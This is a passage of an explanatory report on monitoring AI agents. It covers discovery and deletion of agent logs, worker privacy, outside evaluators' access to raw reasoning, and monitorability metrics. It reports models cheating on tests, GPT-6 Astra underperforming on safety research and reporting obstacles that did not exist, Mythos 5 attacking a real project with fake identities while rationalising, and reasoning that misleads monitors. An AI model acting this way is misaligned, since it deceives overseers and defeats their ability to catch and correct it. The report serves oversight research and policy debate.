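OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under an order the judge approved in October, but it still had to keep what it had already preserved. In November, she ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. It argued that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. The district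 judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order in January 2026.

Most people in the sample had no part in the dispute, and removing names and addresses gave them some protection. An agent's record would be harder to anonymise than a chat because it may contain the user's letters, calendar and files as well as what they typed.

### Records on a customer's servers

Under the newer schemes, the customer stores the logs and holds the encryption keys, while the provider's software searches the logs. The DeepLearning.AI comparison notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether someone suing the provider could obtain them.

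In US federal courts, whether a company must disclose records of an AI agent's reasoning depends largely on whether it has "possession, custody, or control" of them. The provider doesn't possess the text, so the dispute would be about control. Some courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the documents. Others, including the federal courts in New York, generally ask whether it has the practical ability to obtain them.

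A plaintiff could argue that the provider controls the text because its software already decrypts and reads it. The provider could reply that the software returns only a category and a severity, that its staff have no keys, and that the customer can cut off access. The provider seems to have the better argument unless it can update the software to return more without the customer's approval, which would weaken its claim to lack control.

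Even if the provider won, the plaintiff could ask the court to make the customer produce the logs. Doing this for thousands of customers would be slow and expensive, which gives people in the records some practical protection. But a plaintiff interested in one company's agents would need to approach only that company. The plaintiff could also still obtain the provider's own alerts.

### The duty to report child abuse material

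US law also requires some disclosures without any lawsuit. Online providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, and must preserve what they report for a year. The law does not require them to search for it. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag for manual review and reporting, even from customers with zero data retention.

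A person at OpenAI may therefore sometimes see a customer's content even under zero retention. If an agent sorting a parent's mail found a photograph of a child's rash meant for a doctor, a false flag could send it to a reviewer. Most people would probably accept this risk, given the crime involved. The exception is also narrow because it covers only a defined type of image, not everything a monitor finds suspicious.

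### The employee in the agent's record

An agent's record is also a record of the employee who directs it. It shows when she started work, what she asked for, how often she corrected the agent and which tasks she gave it instead of doing herself. Many employers already collect such information. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which more than 70% of managers said their companies had an automated tool for instructing staff, monitoring them or assessing their work. An employer that turns on agent monitoring for security reasons acquires another such tool, even if it did not intend to.

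The AI Act treats systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. A monitor that judges only the agent may fall outside this category. The Commission gives the example of a courier company's system that detects parcels leaving their expected route and alerts only the employee in charge, who then corrects the problem. The Commission does not class this system as high-risk because it supports workers and any monitoring of them is incidental. An agent monitor would fit this example well if it alerted only the worker, but less well if it alerted her employer's security team.

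If the employer ranked its staff by how many alerts their agents had triggered, the system would almost certainly be high-risk. It would resemble another of the Commission's examples, in which a law firm scores its lawyers on billing hours, email responsiveness and similar behaviour, then allocates cases by score. The employer might also have to take on a provider's legal duties, because it had changed the system's intended purpose. It couldn't claim an exemption by calling the ranking a minor procedural aid, because the act's exemptions don't cover systems that profile people (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

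Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that the act's product-safety approach fails to address the unequal power of employers and workers. For example, an employer can notify workers that it monitors agent records, but the notice doesn't give them a realistic way to refuse. For the same reason, workers' consent is usually a weak legal basis under the GDPR.

European human rights law offers some further protection. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had dismissed an engineer after reading messages he sent from a work account, including some to his fiancée and his brother. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had not adequately protected his privacy. They had not established whether the employer had warned him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used less intrusive means.

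A notice that "the company may log AI use" would probably not be enough if security staff could read an agent's speculation about an employee's health. The employer should also expect to explain why it reads agents' reasoning to catch them opening the benefits folder when it could block their access to that folder.

### A deletion request during an investigation

Suppose the office worker lives in the EU and her agent opens the benefits spreadsheet on 2 March. A monitor flags the session the next day, and her employer's security team starts investigating. On 10 March she learns of this and asks her employer to delete the log. The employer has until 10 April to reply, or up to two months longer if the request is complex.

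An employee has a right to have her data deleted if the employer no longer needs it for its original purpose, or if she objects to the processing and the employer has no overriding reason to continue. The exceptions cover legal obligations and legal claims, but not safety investigations specifically. The employer therefore has to show that it still needs the data, and whether it does varies between parts of the log.

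| Part of the log | Does the investigation need it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the spreadsheet, with the time and its permissions | Yes | Keep until the case closes |
| The remark that she hadn't asked it to open the folder | Yes, as evidence about both the agent and her | Keep until the case closes |
| Colleagues' insurance numbers | No, only whose numbers the agent could see | Delete the numbers and keep the list of people affected |
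| The clinic's letter and the suspected diagnosis | No | Delete |
| The guess about her meeting with HR | No | Delete |

Investigators might object that nobody can trust a log that the employer has edited. The employer could respond by encrypting the original, restricting access to it, giving investigators a redacted copy and deleting the original when the case closes. The diagnosis would still be stored until then, so the employer would need a good reason to think that somebody might challenge the redacted copy.

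The worker may not want everything deleted. If her employer accuses her of sending the agent into the folder, her best defence is the agent's remark that she hadn't asked it to go there. The GDPR allows her to request restriction instead of deletion. The employer must then keep the data but can use it for little besides legal claims. She would be wise to ask for a copy before she asks for deletion.

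The AI Act's six-month minimum would not change the result, because it doesn't apply yet, the booking agent is probably not high-risk, and data-protection law overrides it anyway. A lawsuit could change the result, because the employer would have to preserve the relevant evidence if her colleagues sued over the exposure of their insurance numbers. The employer still couldn't use the log for unrelated purposes, such as reviewing her performance.

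Deleting the employer's copy would not necessarily delete the provider's. The employer would normally have to tell the provider about the deletion. But if the provider had kept the flagged text for its own safety work, it would have to decide for itself whether it still needed the text, and the worker might have to make a second request.

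## Who may read the raw reasoning and check the monitors

Many businesses never see the raw reasoning of the agents they use. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, users got a summary of the chain of thought. Developers didn't get even the summary, though they paid for every token of the reasoning, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. OpenAI now gives developers summaries too, and Google switched developers who use its Gemini models from raw reasoning to summaries in 2025. Anthropic is the exception because it offers a mode that shows the raw reasoning.

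### Why developers withhold it

One reason is commercial, since a rival that collects enough of a model's reasoning can train its own model to imitate it, a practice called distillation. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the models' system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), in which OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation.

Another reason is safety. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that models sometimes write dangerous information in their reasoning that they leave out of their answers. A model might work through part of a recipe for a toxin before refusing to give it.

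OpenAI also feared that showing the reasoning to the public would tempt developers to clean it up during training. Asimov's Addendum explains that such training could teach a model to stop writing down its "bad thoughts". Baker and colleagues later observed a similar effect when they penalised reasoning that revealed cheating.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but not all of them justify refusing a customer who wants to read one suspicious session. Distillation takes a lot of text, so a few sessions would hardly help a rival. Privacy is also a weak reason to withhold the text from a business, because most of the private details come from the business's own files. Privacy matters more to the people who work there, such as the office worker.

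### A business that cannot read its own agent

If her employer ran its own monitor and the agent used an OpenAI model, the monitor would receive the tool calls, the outputs and a summary of the reasoning. That summary could easily omit the remark that the worker hadn't asked the agent to open the benefits folder.

In OpenAI's coding experiment, a monitor that couldn't see the agent's reasoning missed far more of the cheating than one that could. That result is only a rough guide to what the employer would lose, because office work is different and a summary of the reasoning is more useful than none. But the employer has to answer to its staff, its clients and possibly a regulator for what the agent did, while its supplier holds some of the best evidence.

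The employer could choose a model that returns its raw reasoning, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. It could also leave the monitoring to OpenAI, though OpenAI's system covers only some kinds of customer request. A narrower option is a contract requiring the provider to preserve and hand over the raw reasoning from a session under investigation. The employer would then have what it needs after an incident without keeping a permanent record of every worker's errands.

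### Terms for outside testers

Outside testers have had more access than customers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was able to read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors (*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). OpenAI has also given several other organisations direct access to a model's reasoning, under security controls, to look for scheming and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In early 2026, developers shared internal models and their raw reasoning with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, for a pilot risk assessment.

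Testers who have access to the raw reasoning may still face restrictions on how they read it. During tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked the UK institute to temporarily use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning. Exame (2026) reports that the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

Both complaints are reasonable. An evaluator can't read thousands of transcripts by hand, so it uses a model to read them, and models from the same family may share blind spots. The institute warned of such correlated failures. If every developer insisted on its own models as readers, an evaluator also couldn't tell whether one agent scored better than another because its reasoning was clearer or because a better model had read it.

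OpenAI had an understandable interest in keeping the reasoning off its competitors' servers. But an open-weight model running on the institute's own computers would also have done that, and the institute could have used the same model to read the reasoning from every developer.

METR has examined monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Diario TI reports that each company could redact material it considered confidential. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

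METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. Readers of the summary therefore know that two competent outsiders found weaknesses in the monitoring, but have only OpenAI's word that they are fixed.

Anthropic gave METR more freedom. It shared an unredacted version of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and the published review covered the redactions Anthropic had made for the public. In another case, METR used non-public material and then publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the company's report does not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. A company can evidently keep the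 right to redact without using it to suppress criticism.

Google DeepMind is harder to judge. In late October, Diario TI looked for a published outside review of the company's monitoring and found none. Davies and Bearman report that the company may grant access to raw reasoning if the access is proportionate to a specific purpose, which leaves the decision with Google DeepMind.

### Evaluators inside the companies

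In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to outside assessments.

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators deep access in October, starting with six people from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators this access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those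 in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models work covertly against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

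| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One from each | Six | Six, for four months |
| Material | Internal code and documentation | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions |
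| Conversations with staff | Some technical staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
| Publication | Broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | No prior approval; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Public reports |
| Openness about limits | No independent disclosure of redactions | METR can say whether redactions were justified | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

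Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain those limits "meta-transparency". Without this right, which the summer's review at OpenAI lacked, readers can't tell whether an evaluator found no problem or never saw the relevant records.

The November programme still gives assessors less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI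 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

Access to Slack would help an evaluator find out what employees worried about, but it would also expose private conversations among people who never agreed to an outside audit. A confidential channel for employees to contact evaluators would provide some of the same information with less intrusion on their privacy. OpenAI's rule discourages such contact, since an employee who wants to raise a concern may not want the company brought into the conversation.

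Anthropic excludes customer data, which protects people like the office worker because METR can examine the monitors without opening her errand. The exclusion also prevents METR from directly checking how often the monitors wrongly flag real customers. METR could measure false alarms on synthetic errands or on records from people who had consented, though neither would quite match ordinary traffic.

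Excluding architecture also matters because an evaluator who sees only the written reasoning might find it readable and still not know how much is missing. Journalists reported that GPT-6 Astra used a looped transformer, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that doing so carries a high risk of leaks.

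### Figures that developers could publish

Everyone without access depends on what developers report. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that companies develop and publish standard tests of monitorability. In the first version of *Transparency Disclosures*, presented at an ICML workshop in July, Davies and Guest asked developers to give qualified outsiders access to the chain of thought and to publish four indicators.

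In their November revision, Davies and Bearman made access a separate indicator and added details of the model's architecture. They chose the indicators from 21 candidates and audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October.

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Audit of the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy) | Partial at all three |
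| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether the reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer | Partial at all three |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses in standard tests | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor performs with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full at all three |
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | Partial at all three |

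Faithfulness needs several tests because it can fail in different ways. A tester can plant a hint in the question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions it. The tester can also alter the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. If rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning makes the model do worse, the original wording may have carried hidden information.

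In OpenAI's coding experiment, the chain-of-thought monitor caught 95% of the cheating and missed 5%. The behavioural monitor caught 60%, so the uplift from reading the reasoning was 35 percentage points. Uplift can also be negative, as in a UK test where giving a monitor the full reasoning made it miss more violations.

Davies and Bearman argue that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. Their audit only partly supports this. Uplift is the only indicator on which any company earned full marks, and a "partial" rating can mean that a company tested one type of task or published a result in a research paper instead of a system card. Even for uplift, the three companies use different tasks and measures, so a customer can't compare their scores directly.

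Davies and Bearman also exclude whether the monitor runs on all the relevant traffic, although gaps in coverage explain several of the failures of 2026. None of the indicators counts false alarms, so a developer could improve its detection score by flagging more sessions. Publishing coverage and false-alarm rates alongside the indicators would fix both problems.

Publishing figures like these doesn't expose anyone's private life, because they are averages. Outsiders need raw reasoning to verify the figures, but that reasoning can come from tests with invented people. Investigating a real incident, however, requires the actual record.

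Disclosure hasn't stopped the decline in monitorability so far. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", drew considerable criticism, and released the model anyway. It then reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that this model was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure may not be enough. Redwood Research proposes that outsiders also verify how much hidden reasoning a model's architecture allows, which would give warning before the written reasoning deteriorates.

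### Accountability when the reasoning is unreadable

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI harder to scrutinize in order to make it more capable. They start from the summer's incidents and call the attack on Hugging Face a conspiracy.

Agents' reasoning might help show whether they conspired, even though no court can convict them of conspiracy. A conspiracy requires an agreement, and network logs alone seldom prove one. Investigators of the July attack could read what the agents had written.

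The office case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the worker's colleagues sued over their insurance numbers, the dispute would be about whether she sent the agent into the folder, her employer gave it too much access, or the developer sold a model that takes such shortcuts. Her best defence would be the model's remarks in its reasoning about what she hadn't asked for. She would lose that defence if the model had stopped writing such remarks, or if only the developer could read them.

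But courts can often do without that evidence. They judge whether an employer was careless by what it knew and what precautions it took, and the permissions on the benefits folder may be enough to decide that. The same is true of larger cases. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Internal emails and safety records may be better evidence of the company's priorities than an agent's reasoning.

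Wider access would also expose more private material and make distillation easier. It could even damage the evidence, because a company that expects its agents' reasoning to be used in court has a motive to keep less of it or to train models to write reasoning that sounds innocent. Training models this way would be worse than keeping less, because missing records are at least noticeable.

O'Keefe and Winter's claim is therefore a stronger reason to keep models' reasoning readable than to let many people read it. Accountability requires a court or an independent investigator to be able to obtain the reasoning from a particular incident, which is possible without routinely disclosing millions of harmless sessions.

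### What outsiders can enforce

Very little of the access described here is a legal right. As NDTV Profit reported when the companies signed it, the White House accord is voluntary and unenforceable. An evaluator's contract may bind the company, but the public isn't a party to it, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason not to sue.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate serious risks, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The article also covers "further appropriate technical means", which could reasonably include the chain of thought, though the article doesn't mention it.

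The UK institute is instead drafting standards for the monitoring of frontier models, the transparency of automated research and risk management. Its leaders told the prime minister in a letter published on 30 November that they would present the drafts within weeks. According to Inc. Russia, they complained that developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often can't check whether developers follow their own requirements.

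These standards will also be voluntary, so they won't by themselves give the institute a right to read anything, but they could settle some of the practical disputes of 2026. A useful standard would set common tests for the indicators, require companies to report coverage and false alarms, and let evaluators choose which model reads the reasoning, provided it runs on secure computers.

Customers could make such a standard legally binding by writing it into their contracts. A bank or hospital that buys thousands of agent licences has far more bargaining power than a nonprofit that depends on the developer for access, and it could sue if the developer didn't comply.

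## How far written reasoning shows what an agent is doing

An evaluator with full access to an agent's raw reasoning still has to decide how much of it to believe. In OpenAI's 2025 coding experiment, a monitor missed far less cheating when it could read the reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in which adding the reasoning had the opposite effect, raising the miss rate from 19% to 51%. Both results can be right, because reasoning helps a monitor only if the agent writes down something incriminating and its reasoning doesn't persuade the monitor not to flag it.

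### Omitting a cause, revealing a plan

Some of the distrust of written reasoning goes back to a study that Anthropic published in April 2025. Researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models often left the hint out of their reasoning and wrote a false argument for the wrong answer.

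The percentages may make the reasoning look less faithful than it was. In a July 2026 paper at the language-technology conference ACL, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For instance, a model given a hint that the answer is C might examine C first and look for reasons to keep it. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

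A monitor can often detect a violation even if the agent's written reasoning doesn't accurately explain why it acted. The office agent's remark about the benefits folder was useful whether or not it gave the real reason for opening the folder, because opening it was itself the violation.

An unfaithful explanation is much less useful to a monitor when the reason for a decision is what makes it a violation. Suppose an agent shortlists job applicants and marks down people with foreign names. Rejecting an applicant doesn't break a rule in itself, so if the reasoning discusses only qualifications, a monitor that reads it has nothing to flag. To detect this, the employer would have to compare results across many applicants, or change the name on an application and run the agent again.

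### Why hard tasks leave more in writing

Korbak and colleagues expected models to write out their reasoning on hard tasks because a model can carry out only a limited number of steps internally. If so, a model should find it harder to keep a long, intricate plan out of the text than a simple shortcut.

Experiments with school maths indicate that very small models can solve short problems without relevant written working, but need it for long ones. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained such models on invented problems for which a program can check every step of a solution. They trained some of the models on solutions to other problems, so the working these models wrote was never related to the question. These models still answered nearly every problem of up to four operations correctly. At 15 operations they got about 20% right, not much better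 than the roughly 15% they would have scored by always answering zero.

The same experiments give reason to doubt that the working is a reliable record. Models trained on correct solutions wrote almost entirely valid working for problems of up to 15 operations, the longest they had seen in training. At 23 operations, they answered 58% of the problems correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid working.

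More than half of the invalid solutions used a quantity that the step didn't call for, but contained no arithmetic mistake or undefined name. In one of the paper's examples, a solution has to include the number of salivary glands in each manatee, which is 21. A model could instead use the number of manatees in a salt marsh, which is also 21. The total would still be right, and somebody skimming the solution would see nothing wrong.

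The researchers also scrambled a small part of the training solutions. Accuracy barely changed, even on the longest problems, but none of the working the models then wrote passed the check. Text can evidently help a model calculate even when a person couldn't follow it as an argument.

These models had 124 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest open models, and they did only maths. Puduppully and colleagues also warn that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written working is invalid, and that they didn't measure faithfulness. But their results do show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning next to it is sound, and weaker still as tasks become less familiar. If the office agent books the right appointment, its employer shouldn't conclude that the agent accurately described how it got there.

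### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

The broadest evidence for monitoring agents by reading their reasoning comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study OpenAI researchers presented at ICML. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations of three kinds in 24 test environments.

| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
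|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a hint | Why the agent's behaviour changed |
| Process | Set a task with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance | Which steps the agent took |
| Outcome-property | Pick a property of the result that they can measure reliably, such as cheating | Whether the result has that property |

Some of the tests involve no misbehaviour, so they will remain useful if models misbehave less often. For example, the researchers can give an agent a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, then check whether a monitor can tell which theorem the agent used.

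The study scores monitoring with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases correctly passed

Suppose an agent relied on a hint in 50 sessions and not in another 50. If a monitor flags 45 of the first group and wrongly flags 10 of the second, its score is the share of the first group it flagged times the share of the second it left unflagged, or 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every session or none scores 0, and one that flags by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

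A monitor can't score well on this measure by being indiscriminate, but the measure doesn't account for how rare violations are. In the earlier example with 10 million sessions, the first-stage monitor would score about 0.90, even though fewer than 1% of its alarms were real. An employer therefore can't tell from a high g-mean² how many innocent workers' records its security team would open.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs. They also benefited more from extra time to reason. A clear exception was a test of sycophancy, where a model changes its behaviour to please the user. Monitors did very badly on this test, which fits the earlier point about violations that lie in the reason for a decision.

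Agents that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, but Green and colleagues found that longer reasoning also contained private details more often. A company that makes its agents reason for longer so that it can monitor them better will probably store more information about its staff.

### What a more monitorable model costs

OpenAI's researchers also trained a series of models of different sizes. The largest used roughly a hundred times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. They compared the models at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the ability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

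However, the small model needs more computing power to do the job. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a "monitorability tax". Baker and colleagues used the same term for the performance lost by leaving the chain of thought alone during training.

Suppose the large model costs five times as much per token but finishes an errand in 1,000 tokens, where the small one needs 6,000. The small model's errand then costs 20% more and gives the monitor six times as much text. The small model may also take longer, which OpenAI's comparison doesn't include. A hospital or bank might find the extra 20% reasonable, but a company that runs millions of routine errands would probably choose the large model.

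The estimate of this trade-off is rough because the researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. They also measured ability on maths, science and coding, so the trade-off could be quite different in office work.

Questioning the agent after it has finished also produces more text, and takes less computation than having it reason longer on every task. The researchers kept the original reasoning in the model's context and asked questions such as whether it had done "something sketchy". This made the agents easier to monitor, particularly when their original reasoning was brief. The benefit was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's answer and not the new reasoning behind it. An employer could avoid longer reasoning on every errand by questioning the office agent only after a flag, but it would need the raw reasoning to get the full benefit.

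### When reading the reasoning makes a monitor worse

The UK AI Security Institute ran its test in a security simulation that involved no real systems. GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It failed to flag 19% of them when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI published the result in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Exame notes that the card does not include the number of records or an explanation of why the monitor did worse with the chain of thought.

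The missing record count makes the size of the increase more uncertain than its direction. With 50 independent records in each condition, the true increase could be anywhere from about 14 to 50 percentage points because of sampling error alone. The range would be wider if many records were near-copies of the same scenario.

The extra text very probably made the monitor perform worse in this test. Knowing the false alarm rate would also help in judging its effect, because the reasoning may have made the monitor more lenient overall, so that it cleared more innocent records as well as more guilty ones. But even if the false alarms had disappeared, the monitor's g-mean² would have improved only if it had previously flagged about 40% of innocent records.

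One explanation is that the reasoning persuaded the monitor. An action log shows only that an agent did something forbidden, while the reasoning may also include statements that the agent believed it had permission, or that the system was only a test copy. A monitor has to judge whether such statements are true, and may accept them too readily.

Another explanation is that the two models share weaknesses because they come from the same family. By itself this doesn't account for the result, because the same monitor watched the same agent in both conditions. The shared weakness would have to concern the reasoning in particular. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra might be unusually likely to accept the kind of excuse that GPT-6 Astra writes because it would write the same one. The institute could have tested this by using another company's model as the monitor, but OpenAI had temporarily restricted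 it to using OpenAI's own models to read the full reasoning.

The monitor may also have missed a few suspicious lines in a long text. If so, it could do better by checking the actions first and using the reasoning only to investigate them.

An incident with Claude Mythos 5 makes the first explanation more plausible. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the institute, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general releases were switched off.

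The institute later recreated the situation by giving the model a summary of what it had done so far. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers edited this summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edit did not reduce how often the model attacked. When the researchers asked the model whether going ahead would cause harm, it often said yes and then went ahead.

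The model often justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in both directions, so the institute's term, "motivated reasoning", seems fair. A monitor that accepted the model's conclusion would treat the attack as part of an exercise, while one with access only to the actions would see malicious code going to a public project.

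Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may well be true, because the act was blatant and a monitor can be told to ignore an agent's claims about what is real. Some models also need watching far more often than others. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

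These results are more compatible with OpenAI's larger study than they seem. In the coding experiment, the agent wrote openly about getting past the tests, so a monitor could read its reasoning as an admission. When an agent's reasoning defends the action instead, a monitor should treat it as skeptically as a defendant's account of events.

A company could get some protection by running the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on the full record, and raising an alarm if either run flags the session. In the British test, this would have kept the miss rate at or below 19%. It would also produce at least as many false alarms as either run alone, so people would probably open more records of innocent sessions.

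Under the GDPR, the British result also makes it harder for an employer to justify reading its agents' reasoning, unless the employer can show that its own monitor performs better with the reasoning than without it. If the monitor performs no better, workers lose privacy without any improvement in monitoring.

### Misbehaviour with little or nothing in the text

Other agents have misbehaved while writing hardly anything about it. The UK institute put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated, while others considered whether an action would count as cheating and did it anyway. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models both said what they had done and called it wrong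 less than half the time.

The institute (AISI) used a monitor to find the cheating and presents its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Stronger models didn't cheat more often than weaker ones. AISI thinks the differences in cheating rates come mainly from how developers trained the models, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating.

OpenAI's researchers found a subtler case in GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model abandoned working solutions during AI safety research and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

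The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half.

Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model judges such tasks suspicious but avoids refusing openly. The reasoning sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, but that is hardly grounds for an alarm, and poor work on a single task looks like an ordinary failure. Comparing matched tasks made the pattern clear without anyone having to read the model's reasoning correctly.

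### The UK institute's trends of December 2026

In May 2026, the institute's Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how AI oversight might change. They expected its foundations to erode unless somebody intervened. Seven months later, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported what the institute had since measured in its pre-release tests of frontier models. They concluded that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

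The most striking change is that GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder maths problems without writing out any steps than any model the institute had tested before. The institute rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the previously tested models reached at most about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

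*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, cites an earlier measurement from the institute, in which Astra got half the problems right at about 30 minutes, putting it ahead of its nearest competitor by a factor of almost 8. The two measurements differ somewhat, but both put Astra far ahead of any earlier model. The post also notes that Astra used far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol while succeeding more often in the tests it discusses, which is consistent with Astra doing more of its reasoning internally.

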